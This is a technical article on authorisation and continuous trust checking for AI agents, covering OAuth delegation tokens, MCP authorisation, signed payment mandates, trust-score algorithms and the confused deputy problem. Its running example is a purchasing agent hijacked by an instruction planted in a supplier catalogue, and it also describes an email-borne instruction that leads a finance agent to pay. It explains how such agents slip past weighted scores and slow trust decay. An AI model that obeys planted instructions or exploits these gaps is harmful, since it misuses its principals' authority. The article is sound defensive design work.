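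Engineers have not settled where in the token the agent's name belongs. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", the field where OAuth already records the application that asked for the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, wants three separate entries: the registered application in "client_id", the person who gave the authority in "sub", and the party using it in the actor claim. The difference matters because one registered application can run many agents. McGuinness complains that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to use them. A supplier that checks only one of these fields could mistake an agent's order for a person's.

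### Tying the token to a key

Developers can also skip delegation between agents. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that sub-agents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to the recipient to come from that agent. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it required proof that they held a key.

An ordinary OAuth token requires no such proof. It is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so someone who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. To prevent this, the authorisation server can put a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, as in the "cnf" claim above. The agent then has to sign each request with the matching private key. In the OAuth extension for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent signs a short statement containing the type of request, the address,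 the time and a unique number. A thief with the token but without the key can't produce the signature, and a copied signature won't work for a request to a different address. This protection is lost if a parent agent gives its sub-agents the key along with the token.

Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. Ordinary code holds the key and signs the requests, so planted text can't get the model to disclose the key. The model can still call the ordering function with the number forty, and the code will sign that request like any other.

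A further measure, the transaction token, limits a request to a specific transaction. An access token usually works for many transactions, so a thief inside the supplier's systems could take one from a crash report and use it to place a larger order. The supplier can instead exchange the access token on arrival for a transaction token that fixes the order's details, including the amount, and pass only the transaction token among its own services. This protects an order once the supplier has received it. The person who raised persistent delegation at the July meeting considered transaction tokens mostly useful within one organisation's systems, though another participant mentioned proposals to extend them.

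### The Model Context Protocol and the absent user

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI programs to outside data and services. Anthropic introduced MCP and later gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, though automated build systems presumably account for many of these downloads. The specification of 28 July 2026 was still the latest in late November, according to the project's list of announcements.

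Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) leaves authorisation optional. If a tool server requires it, the server refuses any call without a token and directs the agent to the right authorisation server. The agent's software opens a browser window where the user logs in and approves the request, and the authorisation server then issues a token for that tool server only. The tool server must check that the token names it as the recipient, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for others. These rules make it harder for a dishonest tool server to use an agent's token elsewhere.

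An agent that later needs more access gets another refusal, this time with the missing permission listed. It then requests a new token that covers this permission and all those it requested before. This saves users from approving the same permissions twice, but permissions accumulate over a long task, so an agent that needed to change a file once in the morning may still be able to change files that afternoon.

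Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation in the July release and considers none of them new in principle. Several concern agents that deal with many servers at once. An agent's software must now check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response names one, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These repairs are sensible, but authorisation is still "built around a person approving access in a browser", according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap that Soria Parra (2026) announced on 22 August in *The New MCP Roadmap*. Callers are increasingly cloud programs acting for someone who isn't there. According to a fuller version of the roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without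 asking the user again. The maintainers plan to finalise DPoP for the protocol, whose core rules currently use bearer tokens, and to define how a parent agent gives narrower authority to its sub-agents.

Companies can also avoid the browser window. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that an extension of that name was stable. It lets an IT department decide centrally which tools employees' agents may use, through the identity provider that already handles employees' log-ins. TheVM method behind it, described in IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), is a token exchange between two applications that trust the same identity provider. Employees no longer face a string of consent prompts, which many probably approved without reading. However, access now depends on a policy that somebody wrote earlier for a whole group, rather than on the employee's decision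 at the time.

Some requests may still be serious enough to need a person's approval. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the authorisation server ask for this approval itself, for example by sending a notification to the manager's phone. In their design, a click on "yes" in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when approval becomes necessary halfway through a task.

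### Assembling the parts, and what NIST asked

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the Kasselman draft came about, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft therefore explains how to combine existing protocols and doesn't invent a new one. At an interim meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought it "more like shopping list of standards" and found the division of labour between workload identity and OAuth unclear (IETF, 2026). Among other proposals, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) aims to give agents independent identities, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several hops. The IETF's workload identity group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and in September 2026 a group document, known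 as AIMS for "agent identity management system", replaced it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a good deal.

The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues considers much the same standards, including MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. It also considers SCIM, for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, and NGAC, for access rules that can change when events occur. The project would cover agents that gather information as they work and may act on it, but not language models that answer only from their training or merely look up documents first. The suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development, so a factory would have to adapt the results. NIST hopes to produce a practice guide with a working example from its laboratories.

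NIST's questions to the public are quite basic, and the Kasselman draft already answers some of them. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent. Kasselman and colleagues propose an identifier that stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists, with credentials that expire quickly. NIST also asks what strong authentication means for an agent. The draft's answer is proof that the agent holds a cryptographic key, preferably one in protected hardware, and it calls fixed API keys an "antipattern". NIST also asks how to make logs tamper-proof and link an agent's actions to a human authorisation. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, and its tokens carry the user's name.

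It offers much less guidance on how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, or on how to apply least privilege when those actions are hard to foresee. Kasselman and colleagues assume a planning step that turns the manager's plain instruction, the "mission", into a list of required permissions, and they declare that step out of scope. Yet most of the difficulty is in that step, which has to turn "replace the bearing on press 4" into permission to order one part, up to a certain price, from certain suppliers. If the language model does this, it is in effect choosing its own permissions. An administrator could do it in advance, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it worth having.

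### Signed mandates for purchases

In payments, companies have tried to record the buyer's instructions in a form that a shop or bank can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, backed by more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on mandates, digitally signed statements of what the buyer has authorised. In the first version, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate for exact goods at an exact price. A buyer who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand, which sets the conditions under which the agent may buy. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

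An OAuth scope such as "parts:order" permits a kind of action, whereas a mandate can authorise one particular purchase. If the manager signs a mandate for one bearing of a named type, delivered to the factory, an order for forty clearly breaks its terms, and the manager can use the mandate as evidence in a dispute. A mandate is probably the best protection available against a hijacked purchasing agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

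A signed mandate protects only what its terms cover. If it asks for "a suitable bearing at a reasonable price", someone or something has to interpret those words, and a dishonest seller can exploit their vagueness. The manager must also control the signing key. If the agent can trigger the signature by itself, the mandate doesn't prove what the manager wanted. There is also no single agreed format for mandates. At the July IETF meeting, Tom Sato presented a "Mandate JWT" and described four independent protocols that address the same problem.

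### Dealing with another organisation

NIST's zero trust tenets don't apply to the anonymous public, whose machines a company can't inspect. The supplier can't inspect the factory's computers either, because it has no device agent on them and no right to install one. Even if the factory volunteered attestation evidence, the supplier would learn only which software was running. That would reveal little about what an AI agent will do next, because its next action depends on the text it has just read.

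Companies that have a contract with each other can link their authorisation servers. The purchasing agent exchanges its token at the factory's authorisation server for a signed grant, then takes the grant to the supplier's server, which issues its own token under its own rules. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this route for access between systems that use different authorisation servers. The supplier relies on the factory to have checked its own manager and agent, much as it would when accepting a purchase order. This is reasonable, but it is a form of implicit trust, and it lasts until the factory reports a problem or the token expires.

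The companies first have to find each other's keys. A draft before the July meeting proposed a standard way for one organisation to look up another's identity system. A participant listed in the notes as Hannes, apparently Hannes Tschofenig, asked what that relationship between the organisations would mean for authorisation.

 The question is a fair one, because knowing whose agent is calling does not settle what the supplier should let it do.

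### Agents nobody has met before

A linked server doesn't help when an agent comes from a company the supplier has never heard of, and NIST's project has put off that case. The lightest proposal, already part of MCP, lets an agent use a web address as its name. The operator publishes a description of the agent at that address, and the supplier's authorisation server fetches it on first contact, so the agent doesn't have to be registered beforehand. The supplier learns that whoever controls the address vouches for the description, which is useful if the address belongs to a well-known manufacturer but nearly worthless if somebody has only just bought it.

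A registry goes further by having someone vet the entries. Software directories already do this for the services that agents use, and Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers that its users' agents can connect to. A registry of agents could record who operates each one and whom to contact or sue when it misbehaves. But whoever runs the registry decides who may trade, and small firms may struggle to get in. Vetting also covers an agent only as it was when reviewed, and the operator can change the model or its instructions soon afterward and keep the same name.

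Reputation could take account of an agent's later conduct, since suppliers would share reports of which agents paid and which caused trouble. This works only if names are hard to replace. Otherwise, an operator with a bad record can start again under a new name, as a vehicle does when it changes its pseudonym certificate. If suppliers respond by distrusting all newcomers, honest ones suffer too. Operators can also praise their own agents through accounts they control, and attackers have more to gain from hijacking an agent with a long good record.

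A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder that anyone who trusts the issuer can check. The factory's bank might certify that the agent acts for a company with an account in good standing, and the supplier could accept this even if it had never dealt with the factory. The supplier needs a reason to trust the bank and a way to check whether the bank has withdrawn the statement. If the agent showed the same credential everywhere, suppliers could also combine their records to learn what the factory buys. At the July meeting, Yuning Jiang presented a scheme for checking several credentials in one request, and a participant worried that someone could capture and replay them.

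The supplier needs much less proof of authority to sell one bearing. It can let any agent read the public catalogue, take payment before dispatch and offer credit only to companies it knows. The factory can't rely on such measures when a stranger's vehicle requests entry, because the vehicle could injure a worker and a deposit wouldn't make up for that.

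## How a policy engine scores a request and keeps re-checking it

Certificates, attestation results and tokens give the factory evidence about a vehicle at its gate or an agent in its ordering system. The policy engine uses the trust algorithm to turn this evidence into a decision. Rose and colleagues describe the algorithm's inputs and the main ways to build it, but they give no formula. Academic papers and the car and telecoms industries have produced formulas, which differ considerably in which requests they allow.

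### The five inputs

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the factory's ordering system for one bearing. The engine starts with the request, which shows what the agent wants to use and what software it is running. It looks up the agent in a subject database, which lists the people and programs the factory recognises and their privileges. It then compares the current state of the server hosting the agent with the known state recorded in an asset database, which covers each machine. It also checks the ordering system's minimum requirements, which the people responsible for the data and those responsible for the work should develop together. Finally, it uses threat intelligence, meaning reports of attacks and malicious software in circulation, which is probably the only one of the five inputs that an outside service controls.

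The factory may set the weight of each input itself, or a vendor's proprietary formula may set them. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the factory may never find out why the engine denied a robot access.

None of these inputs includes what the agent has read. An instruction planted in a parts catalogue affects the engine's decision only if it changes the agent's behaviour in a way the engine can observe.

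### Conditions, scores and history

A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. For the ordering system these might be a valid certificate, approved software and an amount below the agent's limit. A score-based algorithm gives each piece of evidence a value and a weight, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Strong evidence of one kind can therefore make up for weak evidence of another. An old sensor that can't attest to its software might still get access because it has behaved consistently for years.

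The designer also has to decide whether the algorithm uses a subject's past requests. Suppose a hijacked purchasing agent places forty orders for one bearing each. A "singular" algorithm evaluates each order separately and approves all forty if each is within the limit. A "contextual" algorithm also uses recent requests, so it may detect the pattern, but it has to keep a record for every subject, and the enforcement points have to report what each subject does. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms but accept that some organisations lack the equipment. An engine that calculates scores isn't necessarily contextual, since it can score each request without using earlier ones.

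### A good total with a bad factor in it

In an example with invented numbers, the engine rates the agent's order from 0 to 1 on four factors and requires a total of 0.70.

| Factor | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.3465 |
| Device posture | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.2250 |
| Behaviour | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0750 |
| Context | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.1200 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.7665 |

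The total rounds to 0.77, so the engine approves the order, even though the behaviour score of 0.30 is alarming. A score that low might mean that the agent has switched to an unfamiliar supplier and is ordering forty bearings instead of one. The engine would still approve the order if the behaviour score fell to 0.04. A hijacked authorised agent would typically produce this pattern of scores, because its identity is still genuine and its server is still healthy.

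Raising the threshold to 0.80 would stop the order, but it would also stop some harmless requests. For example, an old sensor might have a posture score of 0.30 because it can't report on its software. With the same identity and context scores and perfect behaviour, its total would be 0.79.

Setting a minimum for each factor works better. If the ordering system requires at least 0.50 for behaviour, the engine refuses the order for forty bearings however good the other scores are. The maintenance database can set a low minimum for posture so that the old sensor can keep sending readings. A single fact, such as a revoked certificate or a price above the limit in the manager's mandate, can also veto a request regardless of its scores. Minimums and vetoes bring some criteria-based checking back into a scored system, and each one adds another way to refuse an honest request. If each of four factors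 mistakenly falls below its minimum 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the engine refuses about 4 per cent of honest requests.

In *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2024) call the underlying fault "trust compensation". They calculate separate scores for the user, the device and the communication channel, and each must pass on its own. They collected 29 attributes from the literature that could feed these scores. Some, such as typing speed and whether the user is on holiday, make no sense for an unattended machine. Others also suit one, including patch level, usual location and the time since the device was last reset. Bradatsch and colleagues leave the weights to each organisation's security experts, and have yet to test whether their method makes more accurate decisions than simple addition.

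### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 0.70 in the example was arbitrary, and Bradatsch and colleagues found that real proposals mostly use a fixed number with little explanation. They instead calculate a risk level for each request from nine attributes, such as the sensitivity of the data and whether the server lacks patches. In their worked example, an employee called Alice enters the right password after five wrong attempts. The engine puts the probability that Alice is trustworthy at 0.3 and the probability of damage at 0.1. Alice passes this part of the test because 0.3 is greater than 0.1, even though she is more likely untrustworthy than not by the engine's estimate. The figures are only illustrative, but they show a weakness of comparing the two probabilities, which is that the comparison accounts for the amount at stake only indirectly.

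A threshold can instead come from costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, B the benefit of allowing a good request, and L the loss from allowing a bad one. Refusing brings neither. On average, allowing the request is worth

(1 − p)B − pL

and this is greater than zero when

p < B / (B + L)

If a prompt order is worth $10 to the factory and a fraudulent one costs $10,000, the limit on the chance of harm is 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. A request to read the stock list might have the same benefit but a possible loss of only $10, which raises the limit to 50 per cent. The engine may therefore be right to let an agent read the stock list while denying it access to the ordering system.

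The formula assumes that a mistaken refusal costs only the lost benefit. If the refusal also idles the press and that costs $1,000, B becomes $1,010 and the limit rises to about 9 per cent. A factory that ignores the cost of idle machines will set its thresholds far too strictly.

This method needs a real probability, which the 0.77 in the weighted example is not. *Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines a trust score as the probability that an entity is not hostile. That definition would fit, and the bearing order would then need a score above 0.999. To rely on a score of 0.999, the factory would have to know that only about one in a thousand orders with that score turns out to be fraudulent. A factory that sees one fraudulent order a year can't check this from its own records.

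### Scores that learn

Bayesian updating starts with a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the engine begins with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the purchasing agent is hijacked, well under the limit of 0.1 per cent. The agent then asks for delivery to a new address, which hijacked agents do 20 times as often as honest ones. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The engine should now refuse the order or ask the manager, even though the agent is still 99.8 per cent likely to be honest. When attacks are this rare, most of the requests it refuses will be honest. Few organisations have records of enough hijacked agents to estimate the factor of 20.

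A simpler method for devices that send many reports is to count the good and bad ones. The score is α/(α + β), the mean of a Beta distribution, where α is the number of good reports and β the number of bad ones, each plus a small starting allowance. With an allowance of one each, a sensor that has sent 98 good readings and no bad ones scores 99/100. If it then sends ten false readings in a row, it still scores 99/110, or 0.90. Its long good record hides the recent change, much as the agent's identity and posture hid its behaviour.

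*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect among simulated vehicles that share what their sensors detect. A compromised vehicle reports most objects correctly but invents one or leaves one out. An existing method, MATE, pools all of a vehicle's reports into one score. When vehicles shared finished lists of objects, MATE flagged only 11 per cent of attackers that invented an object, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest vehicles. The new method, SABER, looks for persistent disagreements and keeps a separate score for the vehicle's reports on each suspicious object. The lowest of these scores caps the vehicle's overall score. SABER flagged every attacker that invented an object, along with about 6 per cent of honest vehicles.

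SABER flagged fewer attackers than MATE when objects were hidden (90 per cent against 97), but it also wrongly flagged fewer honest vehicles (3 per cent against 15). It can miss a false report that lasts only one or two frames. It also depends on other vehicles that can see the same spot, whereas a bearing sensor may be the only one on its press.

Old evidence should also count for less as time passes. In SABER, each separate score drifts back towards its starting value. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) uses exponential decay, in which an anomaly from *t* hours ago keeps a fraction e^(−t/λ) of its original penalty. If λ is 24 hours, 37 per cent of the penalty remains after a day and 5 per cent after three days. Decay prevents a repaired sensor from being penalised permanently for past anomalies, but it also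 lets an attacker recover a good score by waiting.

### Keeping doubt separate

A score of 0.5 can describe two very different vehicles. One has sent 50 true warnings and 50 false ones, and the other is new, so nobody knows anything about it. Subjective logic distinguishes them by recording uncertainty as a separate number. It represents an opinion as belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. *PaTAS* (2025), a paper on trust in neural networks, gives the formulas for *r* pieces of evidence in favour and *s* against:

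b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a constant, usually 2. The unreliable vehicle gets (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the new one gets (0, 0, 1). If a decision needs a single number, the engine calculates b + au, where *a* is the base rate, the probability to assume without evidence. With *a* at 0.5, both vehicles score 0.5 again, so the engine has to keep all three numbers to treat the vehicles differently.

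5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies this to emergency braking. A vehicle that receives a warning from another must decide whether to brake automatically. In the worked example, it has three pieces of evidence about the sender's sensor data, from transmission checks, network monitoring and attestation. If one of the three is negative, the opinion is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which corresponds to a probability of 0.6.

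The receiver then adds the sender's opinion of its own sensor, discounted according to how much it trusts the sender. The result is (0.66, 0.11, 0.23), or 0.775. This increase is somewhat suspect because the example assumes the sender has complete confidence in its own sensor, and a compromised vehicle would presumably report the same confidence. The discount depends on a single check of the sender's software.

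5GAA proposes replacing the single threshold with a minimum for belief and maximums for disbelief and uncertainty. Manufacturers would derive these from a risk assessment while designing the vehicle. In 5GAA's example, data from a vehicle's own sensors must have belief of at least 0.52, disbelief of at most 0.175 and uncertainty of at most 0.4. Separate thresholds let a vehicle reject data that has plenty of evidence in its favour but also too much against it, whereas a single total might hide the evidence against it.

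For messages from other vehicles, the example limits are 0.4, 0.70 and 0.6. Since the three parts of an opinion add up to 1, any opinion with belief of at least 0.4 also meets the other two limits, so those limits have no effect unless they are made stricter. 5GAA reports that a research project has validated the method for security, but describes its use for safety as experimental.

### Between yes and no

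In NIST's text on zero trust, Rose and colleagues write that a low score may lead to reduced privileges, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. The policy administrator can also pause a session until the subject authenticates again. Each request is ultimately approved or denied, but the range of approved requests can shrink step by step. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Ericsson, argue that zero trust makes only "binary" decisions about identity and permission, and they want a system that can respond by degrees when a tool starts to behave badly. Their criticism is mistaken as a description of NIST's text but fairer about details, because NIST doesn't define levels of trust or rules for moving between them.

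Sharma and colleagues supply such rules for telephone networks, where one company's AI agent may rely on another company's tools. In their example, a tool that recommends antenna settings starts with a score of 100 and then receives a faulty update. Its recommendations drift from the approved settings, which lowers the score by 18 points. A drop in network performance then takes off 10 points and an anomaly takes off 3, leaving a score of 69. The tool would have remained "trusted" at 70 or above, but it is now "monitored", which means it is watched more closely but keeps its permissions. When the score falls to 45, the tool becomes "restricted" and can only read. It then needs an operator's approval to regain its permissions. If the score falls further, the tool is "revoked" and can do nothing. New tools begin in a "learning" state, and retired ones are "deregistered".

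A trusted tool can't skip a state on the way down, however low its score. By default, it must spend 24 hours as monitored before the system restricts it, and another four hours as restricted before the system revokes it. This stops a brief fault during maintenance from disabling a useful tool. But an attacker who takes over a trusted tool keeps full permission to make changes for at least a day, which allows 864,000 calls at ten calls a second. The rules therefore suit a tool that is gradually failing much better than one that an attacker has taken over. An operator can shorten the waiting period or change the policy to force a faster drop, but only if someone is there to do it.

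### Expiry and polling

A score reflects what the engine knew when it calculated it, so the engine needs to check again as conditions change. The simplest way to force a new check is to let permission expire. If a token lasts an hour and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. At ten calls a second, the thief can make an average of 18,000 calls before it expires. The expected number of calls is the call rate multiplied by half the token's lifetime.

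| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Calls at ten a second | Tokens needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,500 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 300 | 1,440 |

A thief who steals a token just after it is issued can use it for its full lifetime, twice as long as one who steals it halfway through. Short lifetimes also do little against someone who can steal each new token as it arrives, or who has stolen the refresh token used to get new ones. A hijacked agent can renew its own token normally, so expiry limits the damage only if the issuer checks the agent's behaviour before renewing.

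With polling, the enforcement point regularly queries the policy engine to check whether a session is still acceptable. If it does this once a minute, revoking access takes effect after 30 seconds on average, and the agent can make 300 calls in that time. With 10,000 open sessions, the engine must handle about 167 queries per second, nearly all of which return no change.

### Pushed signals

The alternative is to send a message only when something changes. On 16 September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains identity standards, approved final specifications for doing this. According to IT Brief Australia's *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (2025), systems that accepted another organisation's log-ins could not previously get security updates after the log-in, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks.

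The Shared Signals Framework lets a sender and receiver agree on which events to report, about which subjects, and how to deliver them (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events. For example, if the server that hosts the purchasing agent fails an attestation check, the factory's identity system sends the supplier a "device compliance change" event, which names the server and gives its new status as "not-compliant". The supplier can then end the agent's session, or let the agent read the catalogue but not place orders.

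*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight event types. Three report that a session has started, is in use or has lost its authorisation. The others report changes in credentials, token contents, strength of authentication, device compliance and risk level. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale intend the events for "human or robotic users", but no event type reports that an AI agent has departed from its task. To report this, the factory would have to send a higher risk level, which can only be low, medium or high, and put the explanation in a reason field that the supplier's software may not be able to interpret.

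Large companies have started to adopt these standards. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, though Tulshibagwale is chief technology officer of SGNL, which is also on the list. Another specification, the CAEP interoperability profile, is unfinished. Its public review opened in July 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026), but in September the working group decided to make changes and restart the review.

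A pushed signal shortens the delay between noticing a problem and acting on it, but not the time it takes to notice. If the factory takes six hours to discover the hijacking, 216,000 calls will have occurred before even an instant signal arrives. Signals can also get lost, so short token lifetimes remain useful as a fallback.

### Permission during use

Usage control (UCON), the theory behind all this, is older than NIST's architecture. It treats authorisation as a process that continues while the subject uses the resource. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to Park and Sandhu, who presented it as the next generation of access control. Its rules can include conditions, which are facts about the surroundings, and obligations, which are actions the subject must take. According to *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, conditions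 may have to hold before or during use, and obligations may apply before, during or after it. The factory could require its agent to send fresh attestation evidence during a session and file a receipt when it finishes.

In UCON, using a resource can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on. *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems* (2021) notes that these updates can happen before, during or after use. Suppose the agent has a $500 budget and each bearing costs $60. The system subtracts every order from the budget, so after eight single-bearing orders only $20 remains and the engine refuses the ninth. The hijacked agent that splits its forty bearings into forty orders therefore gets only eight. The budget keeps the loss below $500 even if the engine doesn't detect the hijacking or calculate a score.

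Conditions that must hold throughout an activity are especially important for machines that move. For example, a robot repairing a press may reach into it only while the press is stopped. If the press starts during the repair, closing the robot's connection could leave its arm inside. A policy for files can usually just cut off access, but the robot's policy must include a safe way to end the activity, perhaps by withdrawing the arm first.

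Two recent papers extend usage control to AI agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* argues that UCON lacked two features of the agent problem: a subject that chooses its own operations, and effects that occur in other people's systems. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would have the engine determine how much freedom to act the current evidence still justifies. After a worrying signal, the factory might let its agent keep comparing prices but require the manager's approval for each order. This limits what the agent does next, but an order the supplier has already accepted stands unless the supplier agrees to cancel it.

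## What theory says continuous checking cannot do

A policy engine with good evidence, sensible thresholds and instant signals still has limits that no product can remove. Attacks are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the detector is good. A program can misuse authority that it properly holds. A machine can change just after it passes a check, and every check is another thing that can fail. The arguments for these limits require little data but rest on assumptions, and engineers have partial solutions for each limit.

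### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the factory's machines make a million requests, 100 of them malicious. The detector flags 99 per cent of the malicious requests and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It therefore raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real.

In general, let *b* be the base rate (the share of requests that are malicious), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

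bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. A detector that caught all 100 malicious requests would raise it only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
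| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small site that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson thought the site's security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and doubted that real detectors could get their error rates low enough. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds for any site where attacks are this rare.

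Machines make the problem worse because they send so many requests. A single agent that sends 2,000 a minute sends 2.88 million a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent it would set off 2,880 false alarms a day.

Combining evidence helps if the errors are independent. If the engine acted only when two detectors, each with the error rates in the first example, both raised an alarm, it would catch 98 malicious requests and wrongly flag about one honest request. In practice, the errors are likely to coincide, because an honest agent with an unusual job, such as finding a new supplier in a hurry, may look suspicious to both detectors for the same reason.

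A better reply is that a system can handle far more false alarms if it responds automatically than if a person reviews each one. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 1,099 alarms would need more than 90 hours. If each alarm instead made a program authenticate again, which takes a fifth of a second, the total delay would be under four minutes. But a hijacked agent would pass that test, because its credentials are genuine. Responses that would restrain it, such as suspending its orders, also do more harm when the alarm is false. If every false alarm idled a press at a cost of $1,000, the total would be about $1 million.

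*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. Another middle course is to reduce permissions gradually. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a system that gives each AI agent a trust score starting at 0.8. Every anomaly cuts the score by 30 per cent, and every normal action closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. A new agent loses permission to change anything after two anomalies in a row, and the system isolates it after three.

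Recovery is slow, though. In the sample policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of 0.8 to send money. One false alarm would take a new agent down to 0.56, and it would need 79 normal actions to get back. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and the legitimate request in each trial went through. But every trial also contained repeated anomalies, so the results are weak evidence of how often an honest agent would lose its permissions by mistake.

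### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, in which a program lets others use its authority, is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there, including Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

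Nobody had impersonated the compiler or altered its code. It had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy problem to a few conditions: a user lacks a privilege that a deputy has, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. None of these conditions involves a false identity, so checking the deputy's identity more often can't prevent the problem.

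An AI agent's request may originate with someone the system doesn't know is involved. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent uses a valid credential to pay. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't tell that text in a stranger's email prompted the call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that models generally aren't trained to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

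One remedy, as with delegation tokens, is to limit the deputy to actions that everyone in the chain is allowed to take. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that this rules out the confused deputy by design. But if the manager is allowed to order forty bearings, a seller can still get the agent to order forty by planting a line in a catalogue. The seller isn't in the chain, so the limit doesn't account for the seller's lack of authority.

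Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different. In the factory, the manager could give the agent a capability to order one bearing for press 4. If a catalogue then contained an instruction to order forty, that instruction would not give the agent authority to buy them.

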